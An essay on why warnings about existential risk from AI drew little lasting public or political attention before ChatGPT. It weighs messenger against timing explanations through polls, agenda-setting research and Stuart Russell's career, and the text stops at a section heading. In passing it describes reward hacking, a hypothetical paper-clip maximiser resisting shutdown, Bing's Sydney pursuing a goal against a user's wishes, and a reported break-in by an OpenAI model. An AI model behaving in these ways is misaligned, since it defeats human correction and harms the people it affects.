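# Why academic warnings about AI risk gained little public traction before 2023

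## What counts as public traction, and the rival explanations

Catastrophic AI risk, which many writers call existential risk, is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. From 2013 on, a number of academics warned of it in print and in public talks, and the press reported their warnings. These academics included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook. Lasting attention from the public and from politicians came only after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone with an internet connection could try. The two main explanations for the delay are that people paid attention because of who gave the later warnings, or because of what the public could by then see AI do.

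The warning is that a machine more capable than people may be impossible to correct if it pursues the wrong objective. The machine need not be conscious or malicious, because engineers have to give an AI system some objective and sometimes specify it badly. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) describes a racing game in which developers rewarded a program for points, and it learned to go in circles collecting them instead of finishing the race. Those developers could see the failure and fix it. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined the same mistake in a system far more intelligent than its makers. Told to produce paper clips, it takes resources from every other activity and works to keep itself running, because it can't make paper clips if someone switches it off. Whether this argument is sound is a separate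 question from whether anyone listened to it. Brookings accepts the danger in principle but ranks it below more immediate harms.

Russell began raising the problem publicly in 2013. In 2014 he and the physicists Stephen Hawking and Max Tegmark wrote that AI's long-term impact "depends on whether it can be controlled at all". In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit focused on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter on research priorities (the 2015 letter). ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022. In March 2023 the same institute called for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model (the pause letter). On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a single sentence ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war (the extinction statement). Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak,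 convened an international summit on the subject later that year. In 2024 California's legislature passed a safety bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) cites the summit and the bill as evidence that such concerns play a growing role in policy. At the Paris summit of February 2025, policymakers turned away from existential risk. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reported that 64% of Americans held that view by October 2026.

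### Four measures of traction

Traction here means the public effect of a warning, measured in four ways. Awareness is whether people know of the idea, and the best test is whether they name it unprompted. Concern is whether they tell pollsters they are worried. Salience is how high the issue ranks among all those that people, editors or politicians attend to. Government action is what states do about the issue.

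A voter can believe that AI will quite likely wipe out humanity and still care more about the rent at the next election. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered American voters in late May and early June 2026. Some 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, and 6% put AI among their two top issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, a quarter of the whole sample, left AI off their list. About 2% of voters both expected extinction and ranked AI highly, so most of those who ranked it highly seem to have had other concerns about AI.

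Question wording matters as much as the measure. When YouGov asked Americans about the effects of technology, 41% were very or somewhat concerned that *a technology* would end the human race, but the question suggested both the idea and the worry, and it did not single out AI. The 64% who think AI is developing too fast may be thinking of jobs or their children's homework. An open question is a much stricter test. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* series asks people to name the country's most important problem in their own words. In 2026, about 1% gave an answer that Gallup files under the advancement of computers and technology, with no separate category for AI, while 26% named the government. People may still worry a good deal about a problem that few of them name, because every issue competes for the same answer.

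Governments can also act before the public becomes concerned, or long after. Signé's (2026) review of research on how policies come about, *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, stresses that many issues reach a government's agenda and never become policy. It also describes a 2024 study of social media and the US Congress by the political scientist Daniel Schiff, which found that policymakers' attention to AI followed the public's when people discussed its economic side, but not when they discussed its ethics. A warning about extinction might therefore persuade many people without influencing legislators.

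### The messenger explanation

On this view, the warnings gained public traction in 2023 because different or more credible people gave them. The most prominent newcomers were Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop deep learning, the technique behind current AI.

The classic evidence that the name attached to a text can change its effect comes from *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (Hovland and Weiss, 1951). Hovland and Weiss gave Yale history students booklets of four articles on disputed questions and varied the name printed at the end of each. For example, an article on whether anyone could yet build a practical atomic submarine was attributed either to the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, whom about 94% of the class rated trustworthy, or to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which about 1% did. The students gave their opinions five days before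 reading the articles, immediately after and four weeks later. Sixty-one students were present all three times, which made 244 readings.

When the article carried a trusted name, opinion moved towards its conclusion in a net 23.0% of cases (moves towards it minus moves away), compared with 6.6% when the name was distrusted. For the submarine article, the figures were 36% and zero. The name affected whether students accepted the article, but they learned about as much from it either way, scoring 3.36 and 3.26 out of 4 on a quiz. Four weeks later, agreement with the trusted sources had fallen and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen, leaving net changes of about 12% and 14%. Hovland and Weiss suggested that the students had stopped connecting what they had read with who had written it.

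This gives the messenger explanation a mechanism, though a narrower one than it might seem. Hovland and Weiss had no neutral source for comparison, and they attributed the difference mainly to readers rejecting sources they distrusted, such as *Pravda*. If distrust explains most of the difference, then Russell, a Berkeley professor, and Hawking should already have been near the favourable end of the scale, and a still more eminent scientist would have added little. Hovland and Weiss also pointed out that the subjects in their experiment were a captive audience, who read the articles because a lecturer handed them out. Outside a classroom, a famous name may matter earlier, by persuading an editor to run the story and a reader to open it, but the experiment did not test this effect on reach.

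### The timing explanation

The rival view is that the warnings gained public traction, regardless of who gave them, because AI's visible capability had increased. Visible capability means what ordinary people can observe an AI system do or try for themselves.

Research on agenda-setting suggests how this might work. During the 1968 presidential campaign, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw asked voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues mattered most, compared the answers with the previous month's news, and found a close match. Their 1972 paper founded a large literature whose main claim is that the media influence what people think *about* more than what they think. McCombs, in *The Agenda-Setting Role of the Mass Media in the Shaping of Public Opinion*, reports that most later comparisons of how the news and the public rank issues give a correlation of +0.5 or better, where +1 would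 mean identical rankings. A correlation cannot show whether coverage shapes the public's priorities or follows them, and *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News* (1982) still called the evidence mixed before turning to experiments.

Agenda-setting alone does not favour timing over messengers as an explanation, since a chatbot and a famous scientist can both attract heavy coverage. But McCombs argues that coverage raises an issue in the public's ranking only when people find it relevant to themselves or to public life, and that the effect is strongest when they are also unsure what to make of it. The correlation between newspaper coverage and people's own priorities was +0.29 among those with little of this "need for orientation" and +0.68 among those with a great deal of it. For television, the figures were +0.05 and +0.55. Heavy coverage of a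 topic people find irrelevant can fail to make it a public priority, as McCombs thinks happened with the Clinton–Lewinsky scandal. By this reasoning, a reader in 2015 could find an article about uncontrollable machines interesting but see no bearing on her life. By early 2023 she might have watched a chatbot write her son's essay, which would have given her both a reason to care and a good deal to be unsure about.

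The corresponding idea for governments is the policy window, which the political scientist John Kingdon introduced in 1984. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, summarises his framework, in which three streams run through politics more or less independently: problems competing for attention, proposals that specialists have worked out, and political conditions such as elections and the public mood. Occasionally a window opens in which someone can join the three. Kingdon called the people who invest time and money in doing so policy entrepreneurs. On this account, Russell and the Future of Life Institute had a problem and some proposals in the years before 2022, and ChatGPT opened the policy window.

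This explanation is a little too simple. Signé cites work by Thomas Birkland showing that dramatic events do not automatically open policy windows. Much depends on whether the public is already interested, whether the event makes causes and harms clear, and whether organised groups are ready to use it. Such groups were ready when ChatGPT was released, but the release did little to clarify causes and harms because it was a popular product launch, not a disaster. DeLeo and colleagues also report a long-standing complaint that scholars use Kingdon's terms loosely and seldom measure them. It is easy to identify a window after a government has acted. The framework also requires entrepreneurs as well as windows, so messengers can still matter, though how much a persuasive speaker achieves may depend on timing.

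### Two further candidates

The early warnings also gave the public very little to support or oppose. The 2015 letter concerned research priorities, whereas the pause letter called on companies to stop what they were doing for six months, the kind of demand that makes people take sides. If this is what mattered, a demanding appeal before 2022 should have drawn more attention than a mild one from the same year, and mild appeals should still draw almost none today. The extinction statement is hard to reconcile with this explanation, because it proposed no measures, yet news media around the world covered it.

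Company leaders also amplified the later warnings. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) notes that they were prominent among the signatories of the extinction statement, and *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) finds that ChatGPT, as a commercial product, seems to have worsened an existing tilt in news coverage towards industry and away from academia. Signé describes research by Khanal and colleagues that calls the largest technology firms "super policy entrepreneurs" because they can promote one problem over another, offer their own products as the solution, and pay for lobbying and research. This explanation differs from the messenger explanation because executives need access and publicity but may not need trust. If this explanation is right, a warning that executives endorse should gain more traction than a similar warning from the same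 month that they don't endorse. But the amplification may itself be a result of timing. *Examining Popular Arguments* gives an account it considers simpler, in which ChatGPT drew interest and investment to AI, and these in turn raised concern about existential risk.

### What each explanation predicts

Audiences should respond differently to the same speaker at two dates if timing matters, and to different speakers at the same date if the messenger matters. Comparing two kinds of speaker in two periods gives four cases.

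| | Before ChatGPT (2013 to November 2022) | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Academics who warned early, such as Russell | Talks, the 2014 article, the 2015 letter; press reports but little lasting attention | Much the same argument from the same people, to an audience that has used a chatbot |
| Leaders of deep learning, such as Hinton and Bengio | Almost no such warnings | Public warnings from 2023; the extinction statement |

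The top row compares the same speaker at different dates, which isolates timing, while the right-hand column compares different speakers at the same date, which isolates the messenger. But the public saw the diagonal, from Russell in 2015 to Hinton in 2023, where both the speaker and the date changed.

The bottom left cell is nearly empty because the leaders of deep learning, who often spoke in public about AI before ChatGPT, almost never warned that it might escape human control. Suppose, with invented numbers, that traction was 10 for the early academics before ChatGPT and 40 for them afterwards, and 60 for the leaders of deep learning afterwards. The total rise of 50 seems to divide into 30 for timing and 20 for the messenger, but the correct division depends on how the leaders would have scored before ChatGPT. If they had spoken up in 2015 and scored 12, their eminence would have added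 almost nothing until people could see capable AI. If they had scored 50, they would have gained wide attention years earlier without ChatGPT, and the messenger explanation would be largely right.

The other cells are also somewhat confounded. After Hinton and Bengio spoke out, Russell's audience had heard the warning from them too, so any later success of his may be partly due to them. The best period for testing the effect of timing alone is the few months between ChatGPT's release and the spring of 2023.

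Sweden partly avoids the problem, because the specialists there never joined in the warnings. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) read 74 opinion pieces about AI published in Swedish newspapers up to October 2023. Academics wrote more of them than any other group, and computer scientists wrote more than academics in any other field, but no computer scientist wrote about long-term risk. Mathematicians, philosophers and economists did, and one mathematician wrote four of the eleven pieces on the subject. Articles on AI still multiplied from January 2023, and those on long-term risk also increased, though by less. One that accused the leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette appeared on 18 February 2023, a month before the pause letter. Swedish computer scientists cannot have caused that increase, which favours timing as the explanation. The evidence is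 limited, though, because eleven articles are very few, some of them appeared after the American letters had made news in Sweden, and opinion pages show what editors chose to print, which may differ from what their readers thought.

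## Stuart Russell before and after ChatGPT

Stuart Russell gave much the same warning for almost ten years before ChatGPT and has continued to give it since. His case therefore allows a comparison over time in which the messenger and the argument stay nearly constant. He was also the kind of speaker people should have heeded if the messenger explanation is right.

### The author of the textbook

Russell took his doctorate at Stanford in 1986 and moved to Berkeley. In 1995 he shared the field's main international award for researchers under 35 and published *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* with Peter Norvig, a textbook that more than 1,500 universities in 135 countries have used. He researched how machines should make decisions, and few people were better placed to judge what might happen if machines became very good at it. He told Quanta Magazine in *Concerns of an Artificial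 Intelligence Pioneer* (2015) that a perfectly rational machine would have to calculate over the entire future of the universe. No machine can do this, so he studied how one might choose well with limited computing power.

Russell's worry about AI developed during a conventional academic career rather than through activism, though he has since campaigned against autonomous weapons. *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), a set of notes by the charity evaluator GiveWell, mentions a workshop called "The Big Picture" that he ran in the late 1990s. He came away thinking that most people in the field had little interest in the long-term effects of succeeding. Students could read about the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever better machines, in the 2009 edition of his standard textbook, 13 years before ChatGPT.

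### Beijing, and an article with Hawking

On 9 August 2013 Russell chaired a panel called "The Future of AI: What if We Succeed?" at IJCAI, a conference in Beijing that the Future of Humanity Institute (2013), a research centre at Oxford, described as the main international gathering of AI researchers. In his opening slides, *The Future of AI*, he argued that because researchers want to build systems that are as intelligent as possible, and believe they can succeed, they ought to ask what happens if they do. He wrote that success would be "the biggest event in human history" and might also be the last.

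Bryson (2013), one of the speakers, writes in *IJCAI 2013 Panel* that they had wondered whether everyone would have gone sightseeing, since the panel was on a Friday afternoon with no research talks after it. Instead the hall was full, fuller than for many of the conference's plenary sessions. The discussion was intense but cordial, and part of it concerned whether humanity ever faces existential threats at all. When someone in the audience asked what the panel recommended, Russell, as Bryson remembered it, said that AI researchers should think hard and organise themselves as scientists working on biological weapons had once done, and do better than the physicists. This recommendation was for his colleagues and included nothing for the public to do.

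Russell took the warning to the public in April 2014, when he, Hawking, Tegmark and the Nobel laureate Frank Wilczek used *Transcendence*, a new film about superintelligence, as the occasion for a newspaper article. *The Independent* presented the article as Hawking's, with his photograph and the title *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*. Only a note at the end named the other three, and Russell was the one AI researcher in the group.

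The four argued that no physical law prevents matter from computing better than a human brain does, and that a machine able to improve its own design might outdo people at finance, research and political persuasion. They asked readers to imagine a superior alien civilisation announcing that it would arrive in a few decades. They wrote that humanity was responding to the approach of AI with more or less "OK, call us when you get here – we'll leave the lights on". They said that hardly anyone outside a few non-profit institutes was doing serious research on the problem.

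They could offer self-driving cars, a computer that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and Siri as evidence of rapid progress. They conceded that these would probably look feeble beside what was coming, but readers whose phones misheard them had to take that on trust. A sceptical writer at the news site The Daily Dot thought it quite a leap from keeping computers away from nuclear weapons to everyone dying soon, and pointed out that the four hadn't even asked for AI research to stop.

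### The argument of "Of Myths and Moonshine"

Russell made the case more carefully that November, in reply to *The Myth Of AI*, a talk by another computer scientist on the intellectual website Edge (Lanier, 2014). Lanier had argued that AI as an independent creature doesn't exist. A translation program, for instance, depends on examples from millions of human translators, who aren't paid for them. In Lanier's view, people who feared such a creature had reinvented religion and were overlooking the real danger. He thought the danger lay in whatever does the physical harm, such as cheap assassination drones, and that it hardly mattered whether teenagers or an algorithm sent them.

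Russell began his answer, "Of Myths and Moonshine", with nuclear physics. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, then a world authority on radioactivity, dismissed hopes of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine". The next day the physicist Leo Szilard thought of a neutron chain reaction that would release that energy. The episode showed that an expert's claim that something is impossible can be overturned within hours. Russell directed this point at the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had suggested that the relevant timescale for AI was centuries.

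The comparison gives good reason not to treat an expert's dismissal as a guarantee, but no reason to think that AI is close. Szilard had the idea within a day, but he did not demonstrate the fission of uranium with neutrons until March 1939, more than five years later. Scientists have also been right about many things they declared impossible. Russell, however, wanted only the weaker conclusion that experts' dismissals are no guarantee. He argued that a convincing case for a "more-than-infinitesimal possibility" that AI will end the world is enough to justify precautions, even without proof.

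He then discarded some arguments he found unconvincing, such as crude extrapolations from faster computer chips and stories in which machines suddenly become conscious and evil. He worried simply about a machine that makes very good decisions, where "good" means that they score highly on a utility function, the formula its designer uses to define success. The formula may not match what people value, which nobody knows how to write down. And whatever the formula rewards, a sufficiently capable machine will try to stay in operation and acquire resources, like Bostrom's paper-clip maker.

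The first difficulty matters more than it appears to, for a mathematical reason. Suppose a machine controls *n* variables, but its objective depends on only *k* of them. Russell pointed out that it will often push the others to extreme values. In an invented example, a machine divides 100 units of water between farms and a river, and its designer has asked only for the largest harvest. Here *n* is 2 and *k* is 1. Every unit helps the harvest and the river counts for nothing, so the farms get 100 and the river gets 0. A better optimiser would only drain the river more efficiently, because the designer left it out of the objective. Had the designer asked the machine to maximise log(farms) + 0.1 × log(river), giving the river just a tenth of the farms' weight, the best division would have been about 91 and 9.

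Russell compared this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. A capable machine could do irreversible damage without anyone building it special weapons, because billions of screens and most of the world's infrastructure are connected to the internet. This partly answers Lanier's point about the drones.

Russell's modest remedy was for AI researchers to change their goal from pure intelligence to intelligence provably aligned with human values, just as nuclear fusion researchers treat containment as part of their job. He wrote that nobody in the field was calling for basic research to be regulated, which seemed to him both infeasible and misdirected. Edge also published his suggestion that researchers start by having machines watch people and infer what they want. A domestic robot that sees its owner make coffee every morning would learn that the owner values coffee, without coming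 to want any itself.

The essay had obvious limits as public communication, so it is better evidence of what Russell thought than of what the public had heard. Edge had asked for comments of up to 500 words and listed Russell seventeenth of eighteen respondents. CSER's *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014) passed the essay on to people who followed that Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, where he was an adviser. Experimenters later showed the essay to AI researchers.

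### From Davos to the Reith Lectures

Russell soon had larger platforms. He signed the 2015 letter, and that June he told a think tank's panel in Washington that AI researchers were driving the human race towards a cliff and hoping to run out of petrol first. CIO used the remark for its headline, *Will A.I. drive the human race off a cliff* (2015). In September the World Economic Forum (2015) webcast a session with him about machines advancing beyond their creators' control, with simultaneous interpretation in English, Chinese and Japanese. In January 2016 he was on a panel at Davos with the president of Baidu, the Chinese search company. Insurance Journal (2016) found it hard to tell whether hope or fear predominated there.

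In *Stuart Russell on the long-term future of AI*, Krakovna (2015) quotes the announcement for a public lecture Russell gave in Cambridge. It described the news media as having been "full of dire warnings" for months, and named Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates as their source. So journalists were covering the danger through people more famous than Russell.

By 2017 Russell had found memorable ways to make the argument. In slides for a conference that January, Russell (2017) answered those who thought a machine without a survival instinct would be safe. He said that death isn't bad in itself for a robot, but it's hard to fetch the coffee after you're dead. In another set of slides, he asked those who thought it was too soon to worry when exactly people should start if an asteroid were due to hit the Earth in 2066. His 2017 TED talk, *3 Principles for Creating Safer AI*, brought this material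 to a general audience.

The principles became the core of *Human Compatible*, his October 2019 book. A machine should aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what those are, and learn about them from what people do. The uncertainty is meant to make the machine accept correction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a household robot assigns its plan a 60% chance of doing its owner 10 units of good and a 40% chance of doing 10 units of harm. If it goes ahead, the expected result is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = +2. If it leaves its off switch alone, and the owner presses it whenever the plan is harmful, the expected result is 0.6 × 10 = +6, so the robot does better by letting itself be stopped. A robot certain that its plan is good expects +10 either way, so it gains nothing by leaving the switch alone.

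The calculation assumes that the owner can tell a harmful plan from a good one, which becomes harder as machines become more capable than their owners. In an autumn 2022 interview reported in *AI and uncertainty*, Russell described realising in Paris that a machine's uncertainty about human aims would have to be permanent.

Russell's *Human Compatible* received extensive press coverage in 2019. *The Guardian* called it the most important book on AI that year, the *Financial Times* and *The Wall Street Journal* praised it, and it was longlisted for the *Financial Times* and McKinsey business book award. Other AI researchers also endorsed it. One described himself as a convert and contrasted Russell with "outside alarmists and futurists". Yoshua Bengio called the book essential reading for anyone who cares about the future. Bengio would become one of the most prominent new voices on AI risk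 in 2023, but in 2019 his support for the argument was limited to a few lines of praise at the front of Russell's book.

Other qualified people told the public that Russell was wrong. In *Nature* the ethicist David Leslie doubted that a second intelligent species would ever arrive. Russell had imagined a robot that suffocates humanity to make the oceans less acidic, and Leslie struggled to see any intelligence in it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued in *The New York Times* that a truly intelligent machine would have the common sense not to do such a thing. They disagreed with Russell about whether a machine that is very good at reaching goals will also have sensible ones. Russell denied that it would necessarily have them, and readers had no way to check who was right. He replied to the sceptics in IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI.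 They’re Wrong*, but people who read only that combative headline still learned that many experts weren't worried.

Another complaint was about Russell's manner. *Book Review* (2020), on the blog Slate Star Codex, described *Human Compatible* as a "bizarrely normal, respectable book". The reviewer thought that if aliens landed on the White House lawn, Russell could report it so that people agreed it was an interesting story and then turned to the sports page. The reviewer meant this partly as praise. Russell was not always so calm, which weakens the case that his manner delayed public concern by making the end of the world sound manageable. He had talked in Washington of a cliff and in Beijing of the last event in human history, and the lecture that brought him to the Carnegie Council (2020) for an interview was titled "How Not to Destroy the World with AI".

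In 2021 Russell gave the Reith Lectures, a prestigious annual BBC radio series. He spoke on "Living with Artificial Intelligence" and called the first of his four lectures "The Biggest Event in Human History", a phrase from his Beijing slides. Prospect, a British magazine, reported an example he was using at the time, in which a machine asked to sell more fertility treatment learns to encourage people to put off having children. The Day, in *The most profound change in human history*, called the opening lecture at the British Library an explosive warning. Yet Russell also told his audience that existing machines could not surpass human intelligence, since each did well only at the tasks people had trained it for. The loss of human control also competed for attention with dangers that were easier to picture. Two of the four lectures dealt with weapons and jobs, and when the *Financial Times*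 covered his views that November, its headline was about AI weapons.

The most suggestive evidence of Russell's popularity before ChatGPT is an interview he gave to the World Economic Forum's podcast, *Radio Davos*, in about late 2021. It concerned general-purpose AI and the prospect of machines that do everything better than people, and in 2023 the host named it the most popular episode in the podcast's three years or so. The host gave no listener numbers, and some listeners may have found the episode after ChatGPT made them curious. Subscribers to a podcast from Davos are also not typical of the public. Still, the episode's popularity shows that some people wanted to hear Russell on this subject, and it counts against the idea that he spent the decade without an audience.

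Russell was therefore not entirely ignored. He spoke to full halls and on a national broadcaster, received friendly reviews, and founded a research centre at Berkeley in 2016. But he did not get a response from governments. As late as September 2023, Washington had no regulation designed specifically for AI and Britain had no comprehensive law on it, according to *Spies, scientists, defense officials, and tech founders can’t agree*, a report for *Fortune* (Taylor, 2023).

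### The same warning after November 2022

The *Radio Davos* host interviewed Russell again in the spring of 2023, soon after the pause letter and about a year and a half after their earlier interview on much the same subject. "The world is paying attention in a way that it never has before," he said. Russell, who has the best claim to have been the early messenger, gave the timing explanation for this change. He thought the reason was large language models, the systems behind chatbots, because hundreds of millions of people had used ChatGPT and it had given them "a taste of what real AI would be like".

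In slides from 2020, Russell traced the problem to machines that optimise an objective people cannot specify completely. His example was social media, where algorithms built to maximise clicks had learned to make their users more predictable. The abstract of a talk he gave in the spring of 2023 contains the same diagnosis and the same cure. But most people who scrolled through a news feed in 2020 probably did not think they were dealing with an AI, whereas everyone who typed a question to ChatGPT knew they were.

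He could also now point to behaviour that his listeners had read about or even seen. In the podcast he described how Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, spent page after page urging the journalist Kevin Roose to leave his wife, although Roose wanted to discuss baseball and buying a rake. For years Russell had relied on Midas, coffee robots and fertility clinics to make his case, but Sydney was a real machine that apparently would not drop a goal when a person asked it to. He admitted the behaviour might have other explanations, and he wasn't much worried about GPT-4 itself escaping control, since it seemed bad at long-term planning.

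The example changed his argument slightly. In 2014 he saw the danger in a designer writing down the wrong objective. In 2023 he suggested that a system trained to imitate human writing might pick up goals of its own that nobody had specified, because people have goals when they write.

His requests to governments changed much more. In 2014 he had thought regulating basic research was misdirected, but he had now signed a letter calling for a halt to some of it. When the podcast host asked him for rules in the spring of 2023, Russell said he wasn't ready to list five, and began with a ban on machines impersonating people. By September, at the CogX festival in London, he had a list of red lines. Taylor reported that he wanted governments to forbid AI systems from copying themselves or breaking into other people's computers. Any system that did either would come off the market immediately, and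 its developer would pay 10% of its annual revenue.

At the same event he returned to his analogy of an alien arrival. The aliens had been sending emails to announce it for about a decade, he said, and "we have been sending back an 'out of office' auto-reply". In 2014 he had used the analogy to criticize experts for neglecting a research problem, but now he used it to criticize governments for failing to regulate. He blamed this failure on technology companies, which he said had spent decades telling governments that regulation stifles innovation.

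Russell testified before the US Senate in July 2023. *Time* magazine later put him on its list of the 100 most influential people in AI, and in 2025 the Royal Society elected him a fellow. Smith and Worthington interviewed him for a Berkeley alumni podcast in *Will AI Be Humanity's Last Act?* and introduced him with his line about the last event in human history, which was by then more than a decade old. In *Newsweek* in January 2025, he called the race between AI companies a race towards the edge of a cliff, reusing an image he had shown his Washington audience ten years earlier. That October he signed a call for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The call gathered more than 130,000 signatures.

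Russell's sense of how much time remained has shifted with the technology. In an interview that December, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), he suspected that large language models had more or less plateaued. They had not, and within a year he sounded much more alarmed. Gardels reported his views in *AI Has Already Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition* in 2026, after an OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

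Russell distinguished the moment when people lose control of AI from an earlier, less visible one, after which too little time remains to solve the problem. He said that most of the people he talked to thought the earlier moment had passed. He also described a conversation with the head of a leading AI company, who expected governments to act only after a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl and considered that the best case. In *AI: What If We Succeed?*, a talk that reused the title of the Beijing panel, he told fellow researchers that AI systems more capable than people would need formal mathematical guarantees. He had also wanted provable alignment in 2014, but as a research goal for the field.

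### How far to trust his explanation

Russell has a stake in this explanation. If people started listening because the technology arrived, then his argument was right all along and his audience was slow to accept it. He also wants governments to regulate technology companies, so it suits him to blame them for the delay. However, he credits the breakthrough to a commercial chatbot rather than to himself, which counts against vanity as a motive. He also did not invent the explanation afterwards, since GiveWell's notes from February 2014 record him observing that concern outside the field had risen over the previous few years as AI developed faster.

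Of Russell's two explanations, corporate lobbying might account for the shortage of laws both before and after 2022. It can't account for the change in public attention, because companies did not stop lobbying when ChatGPT appeared. The language models at least arrived at the right time to explain that change. But the invitations and questions Russell received are a poor sample of what the wider public thought, and journalists' later accounts are also weak evidence of it. Air Mail, an online magazine, reported in August 2026 that "no one much listened" to him until ChatGPT came along, after which everyone from Donald Trump to Xi Jinping was hearing his warnings. This overlooks his Reith Lectures, and it would be hard to show that either president was hearing his warnings.

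A more serious difficulty is that Russell also changed somewhat. He was better known in 2023 than in 2013, partly because of the platforms he had had in between. He was also demanding more, which may have drawn some of the extra attention. The *Radio Davos* interview suggests that his demands were not the main cause, since he already found the world paying attention when he had hardly any rules to propose, although he had signed the pause letter by then.

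Other well-known people were also warning about AI. Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak had signed the pause letter with Russell, and Hinton and Bengio had both signed the extinction statement by the time he told the CogX audience about the aliens' emails.

Russell had warned about AI alongside famous people before 2023. In 2014 he shared a byline with a Nobel laureate and with Stephen Hawking, who was far better known to the public than Geoffrey Hinton has ever been. Within a year, Musk and Gates were making headlines about the same danger. The warnings had both celebrity backing and Russell's expertise, but they got newspaper coverage without gaining a lasting place in politics. So if the messenger mattered in 2023, it can't have been merely because someone famous, or someone with a distinguished record in AI, was finally willing to speak.

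The early warnings lacked agreement among the people building the technology. In 2019 a reader could compare Russell's views with Mitchell's and reasonably conclude that the experts were divided. By mid-2023 two of the founders of deep learning and the heads of leading AI companies had publicly endorsed the warnings, which a layperson could find alarming without following the argument. Russell's career can't show how much this agreement mattered, because he never had it before ChatGPT and gained it within about six months of the release, so its effect can't be separated from that of ChatGPT itself.

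## The open letters of 2015 and 2023 compared

The 2015 letter was signed by Russell, Hawking, Musk, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and all three founders of DeepMind, the AI company that Google had bought a year earlier. The Future of Life Institute organised both this letter and the pause letter, and many of the same people later signed the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement. Comparing the three texts therefore controls for who gave the warning better than comparing Russell in 2015 with Hinton in 2023, although the 2015 letter was much milder than the other two.

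### What the signatories asked for in 2015

The 2015 letter came out of a private conference in Puerto Rico. According to CRASSH, a humanities research centre at Cambridge, the institute organised the conference with Cambridge's centre for existential risk, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, paid for it. About 70 researchers met at a San Juan hotel for three days from 2 January 2015. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) reported that the organisers invited no journalists and would not release a full list of attendees, because they wanted people to speak candidly.

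The Future of Life Institute's 2015 open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, has four paragraphs and about 450 words. More than half of it describes the progress of AI and its likely benefits, which might include an end to disease and poverty. The signatories recommended more research on making AI systems "robust and beneficial", by which they meant systems that do what people want. The closest they came to a warning was the phrase "avoiding potential pitfalls". The words "risk", "danger" and "extinction" do not appear. The signatories did not ask for regulation or a slowdown. Members of the public who agreed with the letter could do little except sign it.

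Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) set out the details in a document attached to the letter, under the same title. They began with problems that economists, lawyers and engineers would face fairly soon, such as which jobs machines would take and in what order, and who should be liable when a self-driving car crashes. If such cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual deaths on American roads, they wrote, the makers might get 20,000 lawsuits instead of 20,000 thank-you notes. They also asked whether anyone could define autonomous weapons precisely enough to ban them.

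The technical part of "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence", the document that accompanied the 2015 letter, covers four kinds of research. Verification means proving that a system meets its specification. Validity means making sure that a system that meets its specification doesn't do something nobody wanted. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner that has to pick up as much dirt as possible, and can empty its own container, will repeatedly dump and clean up the same dirt. Security means preventing outsiders from manipulating the system. Control means being able to correct a system after it has started running, or in the document's words, "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?"

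Russell and colleagues then went through the same four headings again for systems that might one day outperform people at most cognitive tasks. The argument about losing control that Russell had made in "Of Myths and Moonshine" appeared here, in the last pages. They wanted research on "corrigible" systems, which would not resist correction. But they presented these concerns as a list of research topics, and they quoted an earlier panel of AI researchers whose members were mostly sceptical that machines would rapidly improve themselves. They argued that the danger only had to be non-negligible to justify some research, as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance. They ended by rejecting the label "anti-AI", which some people had already attached to their agenda.

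The 2015 letter gained signatures quickly. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reported just over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers as signatories on 11 January, the day the letter appeared. When *AI Magazine* printed *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) that winter, its editor reported nearly 7,000. The number had passed 8,000 by February 2016, and the institute's page now shows 11,251. Anyone could sign, and the editor noted that signatories included filmmakers and students as well as computer scientists, so the total is weak evidence of expert opinion.

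The first names on the 2015 letter include Facebook's head of AI, the heads of research at Microsoft and Google, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Ilya Sutskever, who later became chief scientist of OpenAI. *AI Magazine* printed the earliest signatories in order, with Musk 37th and Hawking 46th.

### From "potential pitfalls" to evil machines

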